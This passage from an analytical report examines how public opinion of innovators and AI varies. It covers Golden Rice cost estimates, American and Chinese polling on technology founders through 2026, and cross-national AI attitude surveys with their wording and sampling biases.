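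The health estimate depends heavily on how many people would eat the rice and how much vitamin A they would absorb. In earlier research on India, Alexander Stein, H. P. S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim estimated that Golden Rice would save 204,000 healthy years of life annually under pessimistic assumptions and 1.38 million under optimistic ones. Wesseler and Zilberman's total works out at about 140,000 a year, below even the pessimistic estimate, so their estimate of the rice's benefits was not high. The dollar figure also depends on the value they placed on a year of life and on the size of the hurdle.

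Their most doubtful assumption is that the rice has been available since early 2000. The first version contained little beta-carotene. A much richer one appeared in 2005, and breeders later had to replace their leading candidate because it yielded poorly in field trials. If farmers had no suitable seed for half of the decade and the loss was spread evenly, about half of it can't be the opponents' fault. But strict rules for field trials slowed the breeding, and in 2013 protesters destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines.

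The method also can't distinguish opposition from other reasons for delay. It measures what is left over and labels it, as McCloskey's equation does with innovation, so slow officials, technical problems and doubts about whether families would buy yellow rice would all appear as the "economic power" of campaigners. Wesseler and Zilberman (2017) maintained in *Golden Rice*, a reply to critics, that misguided regulations had caused the loss of millions of healthy years of life and billions of dollars. Some loss is very likely, because vitamin A deficiency kills children and the rice would have helped at least some of them, but how much of it to blame on public hostility is far less certain.

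In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing. Its Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, after farmers and campaigners, including Greenpeace, argued that the government had not shown the rice to be safe.

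## The public standing of technology founders, 2000 to 2026

Pollsters studying nuclear power and genetically modified crops mostly asked about the products. American pollsters have asked about technology companies since 2001, and more recently about founders by name, so their surveys also track opinion of the makers. Americans came to view these companies more favorably until about 2017, but have trusted them less and less since. It is much less clear whether this loss of trust has discouraged anyone from starting or working for a technology company.

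### American opinion of technology companies

Every August since 2001, Gallup has asked Americans how they view a list of industries. In 2011, 72% had a positive view of the computer industry, which Gallup described as the highest rating for any industry since the series began. Positive ratings of the internet industry averaged 46% between 2001 and 2005, after the dot-com crash, and reached a record 60% only in 2015.

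These are the main questions that pollsters have repeated:

| Question | At or near the peak | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Positive view of the computer industry | 72% (2011) | 60% (2018), 59% (2025) |
| Positive view of the internet industry | 60% (2015) | 45% (2018) |
| Technology companies have a positive effect on the country | 71% (2015) | 50% (2019) |
| Confidence in large technology companies | 32% (2020) | 20% (2026) |

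When ratings of both industries fell sharply in 2018, Gallup suggested that the cause might be bad publicity about users' privacy and the spread of news online. MediaWell reports that the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that technology companies have a negative effect on the country nearly doubled in four years, from 17% to 33%. Positive views fell about as steeply among Republicans as among Democrats, according to the Benton Institute's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact*.

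Americans still rate the computer industry highly. In Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*, from August 2025, only farming scored higher among 25 sectors. Americans' complaint seems to be with the biggest companies. To measure confidence in institutions, Gallup asks people how much confidence "you, yourself, have" in each one and counts those who answer "a great deal" or "quite a lot".

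Part of that decline reflects a general loss of confidence in institutions. Between 2020 and 2022, average confidence in 14 long-tracked institutions, including Congress, banks and churches, fell from 36% to 27%, and confidence in technology companies fell too. Since then the average has hardly moved, while confidence in technology companies has dropped from 26% to 20%. The share of people with very little or no confidence in them rose from 32% to 41% in the year to June 2026, and Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that no other institution had a similar increase. Low confidence is most common among young adults. In the detailed results, Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), 56% of adults under 35 had very little confidence in large technology companies, compared with 27% of those aged 55 and over.

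### Opinions of individual founders

In July 2020, Fortune (2020) published a poll of 1,276 American adults on the heads of the largest technology companies. Amazon's Jeff Bezos had a net favourability (the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one) of +29. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, at −14, was the only one with a negative rating. By March 2026, in YouGov's *Billionaires* (2026), Bezos was at −31 and Zuckerberg at −37. The two polls used different methods, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the 60-point difference for Bezos is too large to be explained by methods.

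Great wealth does not fully explain the hostility either. In the same YouGov poll, the investor Warren Buffett was at +25, while Elon Musk was at −16 and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates at −21. Respondents also viewed billionaires more favorably on creativity than on ethics. While 27% thought billionaires more likely than other Americans to be creative and 19% less likely, only 6% thought them more likely to behave ethically and 51% less likely.

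Party politics now shapes opinion of some founders more than their inventions do. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) found that 73% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats had a favourable view of Musk in early 2025, when he was leading President Trump's effort to cut federal spending. Majorities of both parties disliked Zuckerberg. A later AP-NORC poll put Musk's favourable rating at 33%, and Fortune linked the decline to his growing power in Washington. Opinion of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also become partisan. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

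A national average can therefore stay the same while one party's voters come to admire founders and the other party's voters stop. Where public attitudes influence what governments allow (the permission route), the views of the governing party's voters may matter more than the average.

### The August 2026 poll of young Americans

The most widely reported poll on AI's makers came out in August 2026. CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine executives. They asked, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*), and respondents chose "trust" or "don't trust" for each name.

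| Executive | Company | Trust | Don't trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% | 65% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% | 69% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | 30% | 70% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% | 71% |
| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet (Google) | 26% | 75% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% | 75% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% | 79% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% | 81% |

TechSpot places the ninth, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, between Zuckerberg and Pichai.

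The shares who trust and distrust each person add up to about 100%, so the results don't show how many people had no opinion. This makes little difference for famous founders, because Pew had already found that 67% of adults under 30 viewed Musk unfavourably and 70% viewed Zuckerberg unfavourably, almost the same as the distrust in this poll. The results for less famous founders are much more affected. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling company Morning Consult, found that in spring 2026, 73% of American adults either did not know or had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic. Many of the 75% who said they don't trust its chief executive, Amodei, had probably never heard of him, and may have answered out of caution rather than any objection to AI founders.

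Polls that allow other answers still find little trust. In June 2025 the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, found that 14% of respondents had a favourable view of Altman, 50% had an unfavourable one and 36% were not sure. In May 2026 Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults which statements they agreed with from a list about American AI companies. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, while 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run them and 24% agreed that the companies are innovative and their technology impressive. So some Americans respect the companies' achievements without trusting the people who run them.

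Trust in AI companies is low, but trust in the federal government is lower. When Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, AI companies scored −14 and the federal government −28. The score for AI companies also varied with income, from +11 among adults in households earning over $100,000 to −22 among those earning under $50,000. The people most likely to found or fund a technology company therefore live among those who trust the industry most.

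There is less evidence about Europeans than headlines suggest. *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, a Euronews article (Lahiri, 2026), describes distrust of AI executives on both sides of the Atlantic. But its figures on executives come from the same CNBC poll of young Americans, and its European figures are about jobs, regulation and AI at work. An earlier survey of five European countries, commissioned by a technology consultancy, came a little closer to measuring attitudes toward technology founders. It found that 46% of the public felt positive about businesses using new technology, whereas 79% of businesses believed that the public trusted it (Euronews, 2025).

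### Trust in scientists

The best international evidence is against the idea that distrust of founders is part of a wider distrust of experts. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people, mostly in 2023. They asked twelve questions about scientists' competence, honesty, goodwill and openness, and averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The global average was 3.62, and the United States scored well above it at 3.86. No country averaged below the midpoint of 3, and scores ranged from 3.05 in Albania to 4.30 in Egypt.

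Respondents rated scientists' competence more highly than their other qualities. About 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, 57% thought most were honest, and 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views. Opinions of scientists therefore show the same gap between ability and character that YouGov found for billionaires, though a majority still thought most scientists were honest.

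Cologna and colleagues did not ask about founders, so their scores can't be compared directly with the polls above. Gallup's June 2025 survey, which used the same wording for science and large technology companies, found that about six in ten Americans had confidence in science and 24% in large technology companies. CARMA, a media-analysis firm, found a similar contrast in the AI debate. Chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in the coverage it studied but were among the least trusted sources, while academics were the most trusted.

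Many of AI's leading figures are both scientists and founders. Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry while running Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics. If people distrust such researchers only once they work for a company, the cause is more likely suspicion of commercial motives than dislike of invention. An experiment could test this by describing the same researcher to some respondents as a professor and to others as a founder.

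### Entrepreneurs' status in different countries

The Global Entrepreneurship Monitor (GEM), a research consortium that surveys adults in dozens of countries, has the closest thing to an international measure of esteem for founders. It asks respondents whether people in their country who are "successful at starting a new business have a high level of status and respect". It also estimates the share of adults who are starting a business or running one less than three and a half years old. The figures below are from 2014, when American opinion of technology companies was near its peak and the Chinese government had not yet cracked down on China's technology companies.

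| Country | Successful founders have high status | Starting or running a new business |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 84% | 5.6% |
| Germany | 79% | 5.3% |
| United States | 77% | 13.8% |
| China | 73% | 15.5% |
| Japan | 56% | 3.8% |

Japan fits the claim that low esteem discourages founders, but Germany and Finland do not. Germans and Finns reported at least as much respect for successful founders as Americans did, yet they were less than half as likely to be starting a business. Germany also lacked a technology industry comparable to America's.

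The question misses much of what matters for AI. Respondents report what they believe their compatriots think, so a person who despises entrepreneurs can truthfully agree. The question also doesn't distinguish the founder of an AI company from the owner of a successful bakery. And because it mentions only successful founders, it doesn't measure how people treat those who fail. Someone deciding whether to leave a safe job may care more about that, since most new companies never make their founders famous.

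People in poorer countries often start businesses because they can't find a job, which raises GEM's measure of activity whether or not people admire founders. A better test would compare answers to the status question with the number of new technology companies in countries with similar incomes, and follow those countries as their attitudes changed.

### China's founders lose and regain favour

China comes closest to providing an experiment on founders' standing, because its government reversed its treatment of them twice in five years. Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, had been one of the most admired people in the country, and young fans called him "Daddy Ma". On 24 October 2020, he gave a speech in Shanghai that criticised financial regulators and accused Chinese banks of having a pawnshop mentality. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to raise at least $34 billion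 in what would have been the largest share listing in history. The authorities halted the listing on 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin.

A campaign against platform companies followed. In December 2020 Communist Party leaders promised to stop the "disorderly expansion of capital". The competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in April 2021. That July, officials ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after it listed its shares in New York. They also banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects. In August they limited children to three hours of online games in a normal week. Ma largely disappeared from public life.

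Official language softened in 2022 as the economy slowed. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan, which investors took as the end of the campaign. That month the Party and government also published a 31-point plan to support private business.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, released a reasoning model called R1 that came close to the best American models and cost far less to use. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang the same day. Chinese media celebrated him as a national hero, and tourists visited his home village over the New Year holiday. On 17 February Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with leading entrepreneurs, including Liang and Ma, and told them that it was the right time for private companies to show what they could do.

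The state's favour clearly changed, and each time official policy moved before public opinion. The listing was halted only ten days after Ma's speech, far too soon for public opinion to have forced the decision. Policy later softened after a period of weak growth, well before DeepSeek gave people a new hero.

Some public resentment of Ma predated the Party's campaign, however. In April 2019 he defended working from nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week, and called the chance to do so a blessing, which infuriated many young Chinese workers. By the time regulators acted in 2020, social media users were already calling him a greedy capitalist. The campaign probably exploited this resentment and then made it safer to express. It is hard to know how far opinion fell or recovered, because censors remove some posts and promote others, and people may be cautious when they answer surveys.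 Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, reports that trust in technology companies rose in China in the latest survey by the public relations firm Edelman, while the global figure fell by three points. That survey asked about companies rather than their founders, and came a year after the state had restored the founders to favour.

### Investment and start-ups after the campaign

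In *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, Ke Rong, D. Daniel Sokol, Di Zhou and Feng Zhu concluded that the antitrust guidelines China issued for platforms in February 2021 reduced entrepreneurship in the affected sectors. Their evidence concerns a change in law, which would have cut expected profits even if everyone had continued to admire founders.

The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the number of start-ups founded in China had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. The data provider, IT Juzi, objected to this use of its database. It usually learns of a company only after the company raises money or attracts attention, so its counts for recent years are always too low. The number probably did fall, but the comparison can't show by how much. Strict pandemic controls, a property slump and American restrictions on investment in Chinese technology all hurt investors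 in the same years.

Total venture capital investment in China rose after the campaign began, reaching about $130 billion in 2021, roughly 50% more than in 2020, according to the data firm Preqin. Investors moved away from consumer internet services, which the government had attacked, and towards computer chips, robots and biotechnology, which it wanted. Founders in the favoured industries never lost official support. This looks more like a government choosing which innovators to reward than a country losing respect for innovators. Baumol's theory that talented people go where the rewards are would predict the same shift.

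Some Chinese founders also face an unusual financial risk. Many investors in China require founders to buy back the investors' shares if the company misses a target, such as going public by a certain date, and some pursue founders' personal assets in court. The risk of losing a home this way is a good reason not to start a company, whatever the public thinks of entrepreneurs.

### Who goes into invention

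The career route depends on changes in opinion leading able people to choose different careers. The most detailed evidence on what leads people into invention comes from Bell, Chetty and colleagues, who used American tax and patent records covering 1.2 million inventors. Children of parents in the top 1% by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Differences in ability, measured by mathematics scores at about age eight, explained less than a third of the gap between rich and poor children.

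Where people grew up affected what they invented. Among inventors living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those from Minneapolis, a centre of the medical device industry, in medical devices. Girls were more likely to become inventors if they grew up around female inventors, but not if the local inventors were men. Bell and colleagues estimated that giving girls as much contact with female inventors as boys have with male ones would halve the gender gap in invention.

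National esteem for inventors can't explain these differences, since all the children grew up in the same country. Esteem could still have an indirect effect, for instance if parents in a country that admires inventors introduce their children to more engineers. Bell and colleagues also argue that lower taxes would lead few additional people to become inventors, because a reward can't attract children who never learn that the career exists. The same limit would apply to prizes and flattering biographies.

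Direct evidence that a bad reputation deters technologists comes mostly from individual companies. In 2018 Facebook faced a scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The next year CNBC reported, citing former recruiters, that graduates of leading universities had gone from accepting about 85% of Facebook's job offers to accepting between 35% and 55%. Facebook disputed the figures. Even if they are right, graduates who turn down Facebook can work for Google instead, so the country does not necessarily lose their skills.

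In the United States, the supply of talent grew while the industry's reputation fell. American universities awarded about 71,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2016–17 and more than 108,000 in 2021–22. Enrolment began to fall in 2025, after companies cut back on hiring junior programmers. This counts against the career route by the test set out earlier, because students seem to have followed jobs and pay. Esteem may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how many more students would have chosen computing if the industry had remained popular. The industry's loss of reputation did not deter investors either. Private investment in American AI companies reached $109 billion in 2024, about twelve times the Chinese figure, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

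Many of the people who build American AI grew up in other countries. MacroPolo, a research group, studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth by its ranking, about 42% worked in the United States, but only 18% had earned their first degree there, while 47% had earned it in China. For these researchers, American opinion of founders was at most one reason to move or stay, alongside salaries, visas, computing power and good colleagues. A country can therefore lead in AI with researchers who grew up elsewhere, as long as it keeps attracting them.

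DeepSeek shows that a country can produce a leading AI company even when its technology founders have only recently come out of disgrace. Liang started the company in July 2023, the month of the Ant fine, and funded it with money from his own hedge fund, so he did not have to persuade cautious investors. A 2025 Hoover Institution study found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

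## What people in different countries think of AI, 2018 to 2026

Most polls about technology founders come from the United States, but pollsters have asked about AI almost everywhere. Gallup interviewed about 150,000 people in 142 countries for the first worldwide measure, the World Risk Poll of 2019. Interviewers asked whether machines or robots that can think and make decisions would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. In East Asia, 11% of people expected mostly harm, compared with 43% in Europe, 47% in North America and 49% in Latin America.

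Those differences existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so chatbots can't have caused them. They also don't consistently follow national income, since Latin Americans were poorer than Europeans but at least as worried.

### The main surveys of 2025 and 2026

The Pew Research Center's (2026) standard question is whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. In the median country, 37% were more concerned and 41% felt both equally, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

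People were gloomier about particular effects of AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality. A Russian summary of the results, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (АПН, 2026), notes that Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to create jobs than to destroy them, by 27% to 26%. In every country surveyed, more people thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than narrow it.

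The polling firm Public First surveyed over 18,000 people in 15 countries and asked whether AI would make society better or worse. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports the ranking. The research company Ipsos instead shows people statements about AI products in its yearly AI Monitor and asks whether they agree.

| Survey | Countries | Among the most negative | Among the most positive |
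|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February to June 2026 | 37 | Australia (53% more concerned), United States and Brazil (52%), Canada (50%) | Israel (29% more excited), Ghana (27%), Nigeria (25%) |
| Public First, June 2026 | 15 | United States, Canada, France | Nigeria, Vietnam, India, Brazil |
| Ipsos, 2025 | 30 | North America and much of Europe | Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia |

All three surveys rank Americans among the least positive about AI. The results differ for Brazil, whose public is among the most worried in Pew's survey and among the most hopeful in Public First's. The global results also differ. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries that Gallup surveyed. Pew had published its much bleaker findings five days earlier.

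Even a high score may not mean enthusiasm. *АПН* lists Bangladesh among the places where excited people outnumber concerned ones, but only 10% of Bangladeshis were mainly excited, so more than 80% must have felt equally excited and concerned or given no opinion. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) describes Southeast Asian countries as among the world's most optimistic and notes that over 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly in the next three to five years. That expectation isn't necessarily optimistic, since someone who expects to lose a job to AI could share it.

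### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Most people trust their own country to regulate AI, but the share varies widely between countries. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports. The figure was 89% in India and 22% in Greece. Among Americans, 44% trusted their country and 47% had little or no trust in it, according to Tangermann's *Désabusé et Méfiant*.

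Ipsos got a similar average from a different question. Its *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that across 30 countries in 2025, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 48% trusted that their data would be safe with companies that use AI. Singaporeans trusted their government most, at 81%, and Americans least, at 31%, which is 13 points below Pew's American figure. Some of the gap may arise because Ipsos asked about "the government", which Americans associate with whoever is president, while Pew asked about the country.

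In 2026 Pew asked people in seven middle-income countries which foreign powers they trusted to regulate AI. A median of 43% trusted China, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. Probably few of them had compared Chinese and European AI law. Pew researcher Moira Fagan noted that general opinion of China had improved in many middle-income countries over the previous year. People probably answer such questions based on how they feel about the country, so the answers may have little to do with AI policy.

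Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that Southeast Asians are both the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. Their trust may make them optimistic, but trust and optimism could also both come from decades of economic growth under the same governments, or from a tendency to agree with survey statements.

### How the wording changes the answer

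*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026, Our World in Data) compares five American surveys. All five are from 2026 and used random samples, so differences between their results come mainly from the questions.

In Pew's June survey of 3,488 American adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. Gallup and Bentley University also offered a middle answer, and again only 9% gave a positive one. Quinnipiac University's March telephone survey of 1,397 adults offered no middle answer. It asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said good while 55% said harm. The positive share was almost four times as large as in Pew's survey, but the negative share was only slightly larger. This suggests that many Americans who tell Pew they feel both equally would lean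 towards optimism if they had to choose.

Roser is right that negative views outnumber positive ones in every survey, but the ratio depends heavily on the question. It is more than five to one in Pew's data and about eight to five in Quinnipiac's. This matters a great deal for international rankings, because if people in one country are more inclined to choose middle answers than people in another, they will look less worried on Pew's question even if both groups would answer Quinnipiac's the same way.

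Changes in question wording also affect trends. Roser notes that concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by only about two to one in 2021, but that year Pew prefaced the question with a short definition of AI that mentioned fairly harmless examples, recognising speech and pictures. Most of the increase in that ratio since then is probably real, because it is large and other American polls moved the same way, but part of it may come from the change in the introduction.

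A question can also suggest the worry it measures. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI could threaten human survival, and 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned. This shows that most Americans will express concern when a pollster raises the possibility, though Roser takes it to mean that most believe there is such a risk. Far fewer might have mentioned extinction if Quinnipiac had asked them to list their worries about AI.

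### Samples, habits of answering and fear

Roser left out polls that use opt-in online panels, which anyone can join. One such poll suggested that a fifth of American adults under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% said so when Pew put the question to a random sample. Ipsos uses these panels for its international survey, and Public First also polls mostly online.

The problem is worse in poorer countries, where online panels miss most people in villages and many older people in cities. Ipsos warns that its samples in countries such as India and Indonesia are more urban, educated and affluent than the population, and KPMG's panels have the same weakness. Suppose 40% of a country's adults are online, and 60% of them expect AI to do good, compared with 40% of those who are offline. The true national figure is 48%, but an online poll would report 60%. The same kind of poll would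 be much more accurate in rich countries, where almost everyone is online. Online surveys can therefore exaggerate how much more hopeful people in poor countries are about AI than people in rich ones.

Even in face-to-face interviews, which it uses in many middle-income countries, Pew finds less concern about AI there than in rich countries. But it surveys Americans and Australians online, and people may be more polite to a visitor than to a screen, so some of the gap may come from the difference in method.

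People in some countries also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, which inflates both excitement and nervousness on Ipsos's questions. Ipsos found that on average 52% of people were excited about AI products and 53% were nervous about them, so some people must have agreed with both statements. Subtracting the nervous share from the excited share in each country removes most of this effect. It won't help with Pew's question, where the risk is that people prefer the middle answer.

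The figures David Sacks cited, which showed far more optimism in China than in the United States, match Ipsos's 2024 survey, so the Chinese respondents were online and probably better off than average. They may also have hidden their opinions, since they live under authoritarian rule and AI is a national priority of the Communist Party. Political scientists have used list experiments to measure how much people hide their views. Half the respondents see a list of harmless statements, and the other half see the same list with a sensitive one added. Everyone says only how many statements they agree with, so researchers can estimate support for the sensitive one from the difference between the two averages, without learning any individual's answer. Erin Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in China and found that support for the Party was between 50% and 70%, compared with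 over 90% when they asked directly.

It would be wrong to subtract 30 points from Chinese optimism about AI on that basis, because saying that a chatbot makes you nervous is much safer than criticising the Party. Respondents' caution is more likely to distort answers about whether the government can be trusted to regulate AI, because answering "no" means criticising the government.

### Why people in richer countries worry more

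Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* uses Pew's 2025 data and finds that people in richer countries are consistently more pessimistic about AI, and that English-speaking countries are among the most sceptical. English is also an official language in Singapore and Nigeria, so language can't be the main reason for this scepticism.

One possible reason is that AI threatens more jobs in rich countries, where more people work at desks. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging ones and 26% in low-income ones. Pew's results on jobs roughly fit this explanation. In Australia and South Korea, 76% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 71% in the United States and 61% in Canada and Britain.

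Fear of job losses is a poor guide to overall concern about AI. In 2026 young people were more likely than older people to expect job losses, but older people were still more likely to be concerned about AI in general. If jobs were the main source of concern, young people should have been more concerned. Jobs may explain more of the growth in concern over the past few years, since most of it has come from young people, especially in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

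People in poorer countries may also hope that AI will help them catch up. Ipsos found that the countries most excited about AI were generally the ones whose people most expected it to help their economies, and *GZERO Media* links optimism in developing countries to hopes of growth. This evidence is limited because expecting AI to bring benefits is almost the same opinion as being excited about it. Pew's findings suggest that the hope is modest. Even in Pakistan, which had the highest share expecting AI to reduce inequality, only 24% did.

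Fagan favours familiarity as the explanation. She says that people in richer countries have heard more about AI, and that those who have heard more are more likely to expect it to destroy jobs. The gap in awareness is large. In 2025, about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya, according to the Pew Research Center.

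Familiarity with AI does not explain the differences among rich countries well, though. In 2026 more than half of people in Japan, Germany, France and Singapore had heard a lot about AI. The share was slightly lower in the United States (48%) and Canada (47%), yet Americans and Canadians were among the most worried in the survey. Within countries, however, the Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people with less education and those who use the internet less were more likely to be concerned. Knowing about AI may make people expect job losses but also make the technology seem less strange.

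A country's experience of growth might matter more than its present income. Greeks and Italians, whose economies have stagnated for much of this century, were among the most concerned about AI in 2025. If past growth does matter more, the expectation of catching up with richer countries would be one case of a broader belief that new technology will improve life because it has before. American attitudes are hard to explain this way, since the US economy has grown faster than most of Europe's and the country has gained more from AI than any other. Running the same survey in a few dozen countries could test whether growth over a respondent's lifetime predicts concern better than current income does.

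### Singapore, South Korea and Israel

South Korea is the clearest exception to the income pattern. In 2025 only 16% of its people were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with half of Americans. Yet South Koreans were joint first in 2026 in expecting job losses, and 54% thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor, the highest share of any country surveyed. They seem to expect much the same harms as Americans but feel less alarmed.

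Part of the explanation is that many South Koreans chose the middle answer. In 2026, 21% were mainly excited and fewer were mainly concerned, so at least 58% must have said they were equally excited and concerned or given no answer. A question like Quinnipiac's might well make them look more worried. But a preference for middle answers can't explain why more South Koreans were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

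South Koreans also have reasons to expect national gains from AI. The country makes much of the world's advanced memory, which AI data centres need, and its working-age population is shrinking, so software that replaces workers is less of a threat than it would be elsewhere. Older South Koreans have seen their country go from poor to rich by mastering foreign technology. Jasanoff and Kim describe how its leaders once told that story about nuclear power, and officials can easily tell it again about AI.

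Singapore is also rich and well informed about AI, but its people trust their government to regulate it far more than Americans trust theirs. This fits the idea that confidence in regulators reduces worry, but Singaporeans may also say they trust the government because they are reluctant to criticise one that has held power since 1959. Some still worry about work, and younger Singaporeans are more likely than older ones to fear job losses.

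Israel, where 29% were mainly excited, is a third rich country with a fairly hopeful public. All three are small or medium-sized states that depend heavily on technology for exports and, in different ways, for defence. These similarities may not explain their hopefulness, since India and Nigeria are also hopeful and share few of them. The Economics Observatory observes that the most hopeful countries have less in common than the sceptical ones.

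### What predicts a favourable view of AI

Flanders and Nungsari examined which people within a country favour AI, which national averages can't show. Their World Values Survey data came from interviews that began in 2024 or 2025. About 4,700 of the 40,960 respondents said they had never heard of AI. Among the 33,803 who gave a clear opinion, 57% thought it was good for humanity.

To find out what distinguished them, Flanders and Nungsari trained a computer model on 287 other pieces of information about each person, such as age, education, religion and confidence in various institutions. They left out anything that would identify a person's country, then tested the model on people who were not in the training data. The model is a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it.

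Given one person who thinks AI is good and another who thinks it is bad, the model would correctly identify which is which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The best predictor of a favourable view was the belief that science and technology make the world better. Openness to letting experts make decisions, a university education and regular email use also predicted a favourable view.

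The science question was the strongest predictor of opinions, but the model was still right about 75% of the time without it, partly because other answers contain some of the same information. When Flanders and Nungsari built a separate model for each of the 24 countries, the science question regularly ranked among the ten most useful predictors in 20 of them. No other question did so in more than five.

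They also sorted people into 11 groups with similar values and circumstances, without using their opinions of AI. The share with a favourable view ranged from 49% among one group of religious traditionalists to 62% among secular people who value private choice and have little confidence in institutions. Three other religious groups were almost as favourable as the secular one. Group membership accounted for less than 1% of the variation in opinion. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore between people with similar values, and claims that a particular culture embraces or rejects AI leave it out.

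The link between optimism about science and support for AI was strongest in rich countries. In a group of ten that included Canada, Japan, Sweden and the United States, people were 14 percentage points more likely to favour AI if their optimism about science was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average person and someone more optimistic than five in six compatriots. The figure was 8 points in a mixed group that included Nigeria, Peru and Malaysia. There was no clear link in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, where a model trained on the other countries often predicted support for AI little better than guessing would.

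These data also cast doubt on the idea that richer countries are always more worried about AI. Among people with an opinion, 61% in the mostly rich group were favourable, compared with 57% in the mixed group and 66% in the four countries without a clear link to science. If we count people who had never heard of AI as not favourable, the rich group ranks first at roughly 57%, ahead of the other two at 54% and 50%. Perhaps people in rich countries worry about AI in their daily lives but still think it will be good for humanity. The survey also offered no middle answer, which seems to raise the favourable percentages.

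### Trusting institutions or replacing them

Flanders and Nungsari name two opposite ways institutions might affect attitudes toward AI. Stewardship means trusting the authorities to govern AI well, and substitution means wanting machines to replace authorities that people distrust. For example, a citizen who trusts the tax office might welcome software that helps its inspectors find mistakes, while someone who has had to bribe an inspector might welcome software that replaces inspectors.

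There is some evidence for the second attitude. Flanders and Nungsari cite an experiment by Maria Molina and Shyam Sundar in which people who distrusted other humans were more willing to trust AI to moderate online posts. That doesn't show that distrust of a government has the same effect.

The World Values Survey contains signs of both attitudes. The most favourable of the 11 groups had relatively little confidence in institutions, as substitution would predict. But within that group, people with more confidence in institutions were more favourable, as stewardship would predict. The survey had no question about whether respondents wanted AI to assist the authorities or replace them, so it can't show which attitude they held.

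The study also cannot show that optimism about science causes a favourable view of AI. Respondents took the survey only once, and someone who had enjoyed using ChatGPT might already have come to think better of technology in general. A cheerful temperament could also lead someone to answer both questions favourably. Because the model divides predictive importance among overlapping answers, a small change in the list of questions could make a predictor look more or less important. The survey covered science and AI but not the people who develop either, so it did not directly measure esteem for innovators.

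Flanders and Nungsari suggest an experiment that could distinguish stewardship from substitution. Researchers would describe the same AI system to all participants but randomly vary which institution runs it, who owns it and how much control humans keep. If people who distrust their government liked the system more when it replaced officials than when it assisted them, that would be good evidence for substitution.

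## Whether trusting countries adopt AI faster

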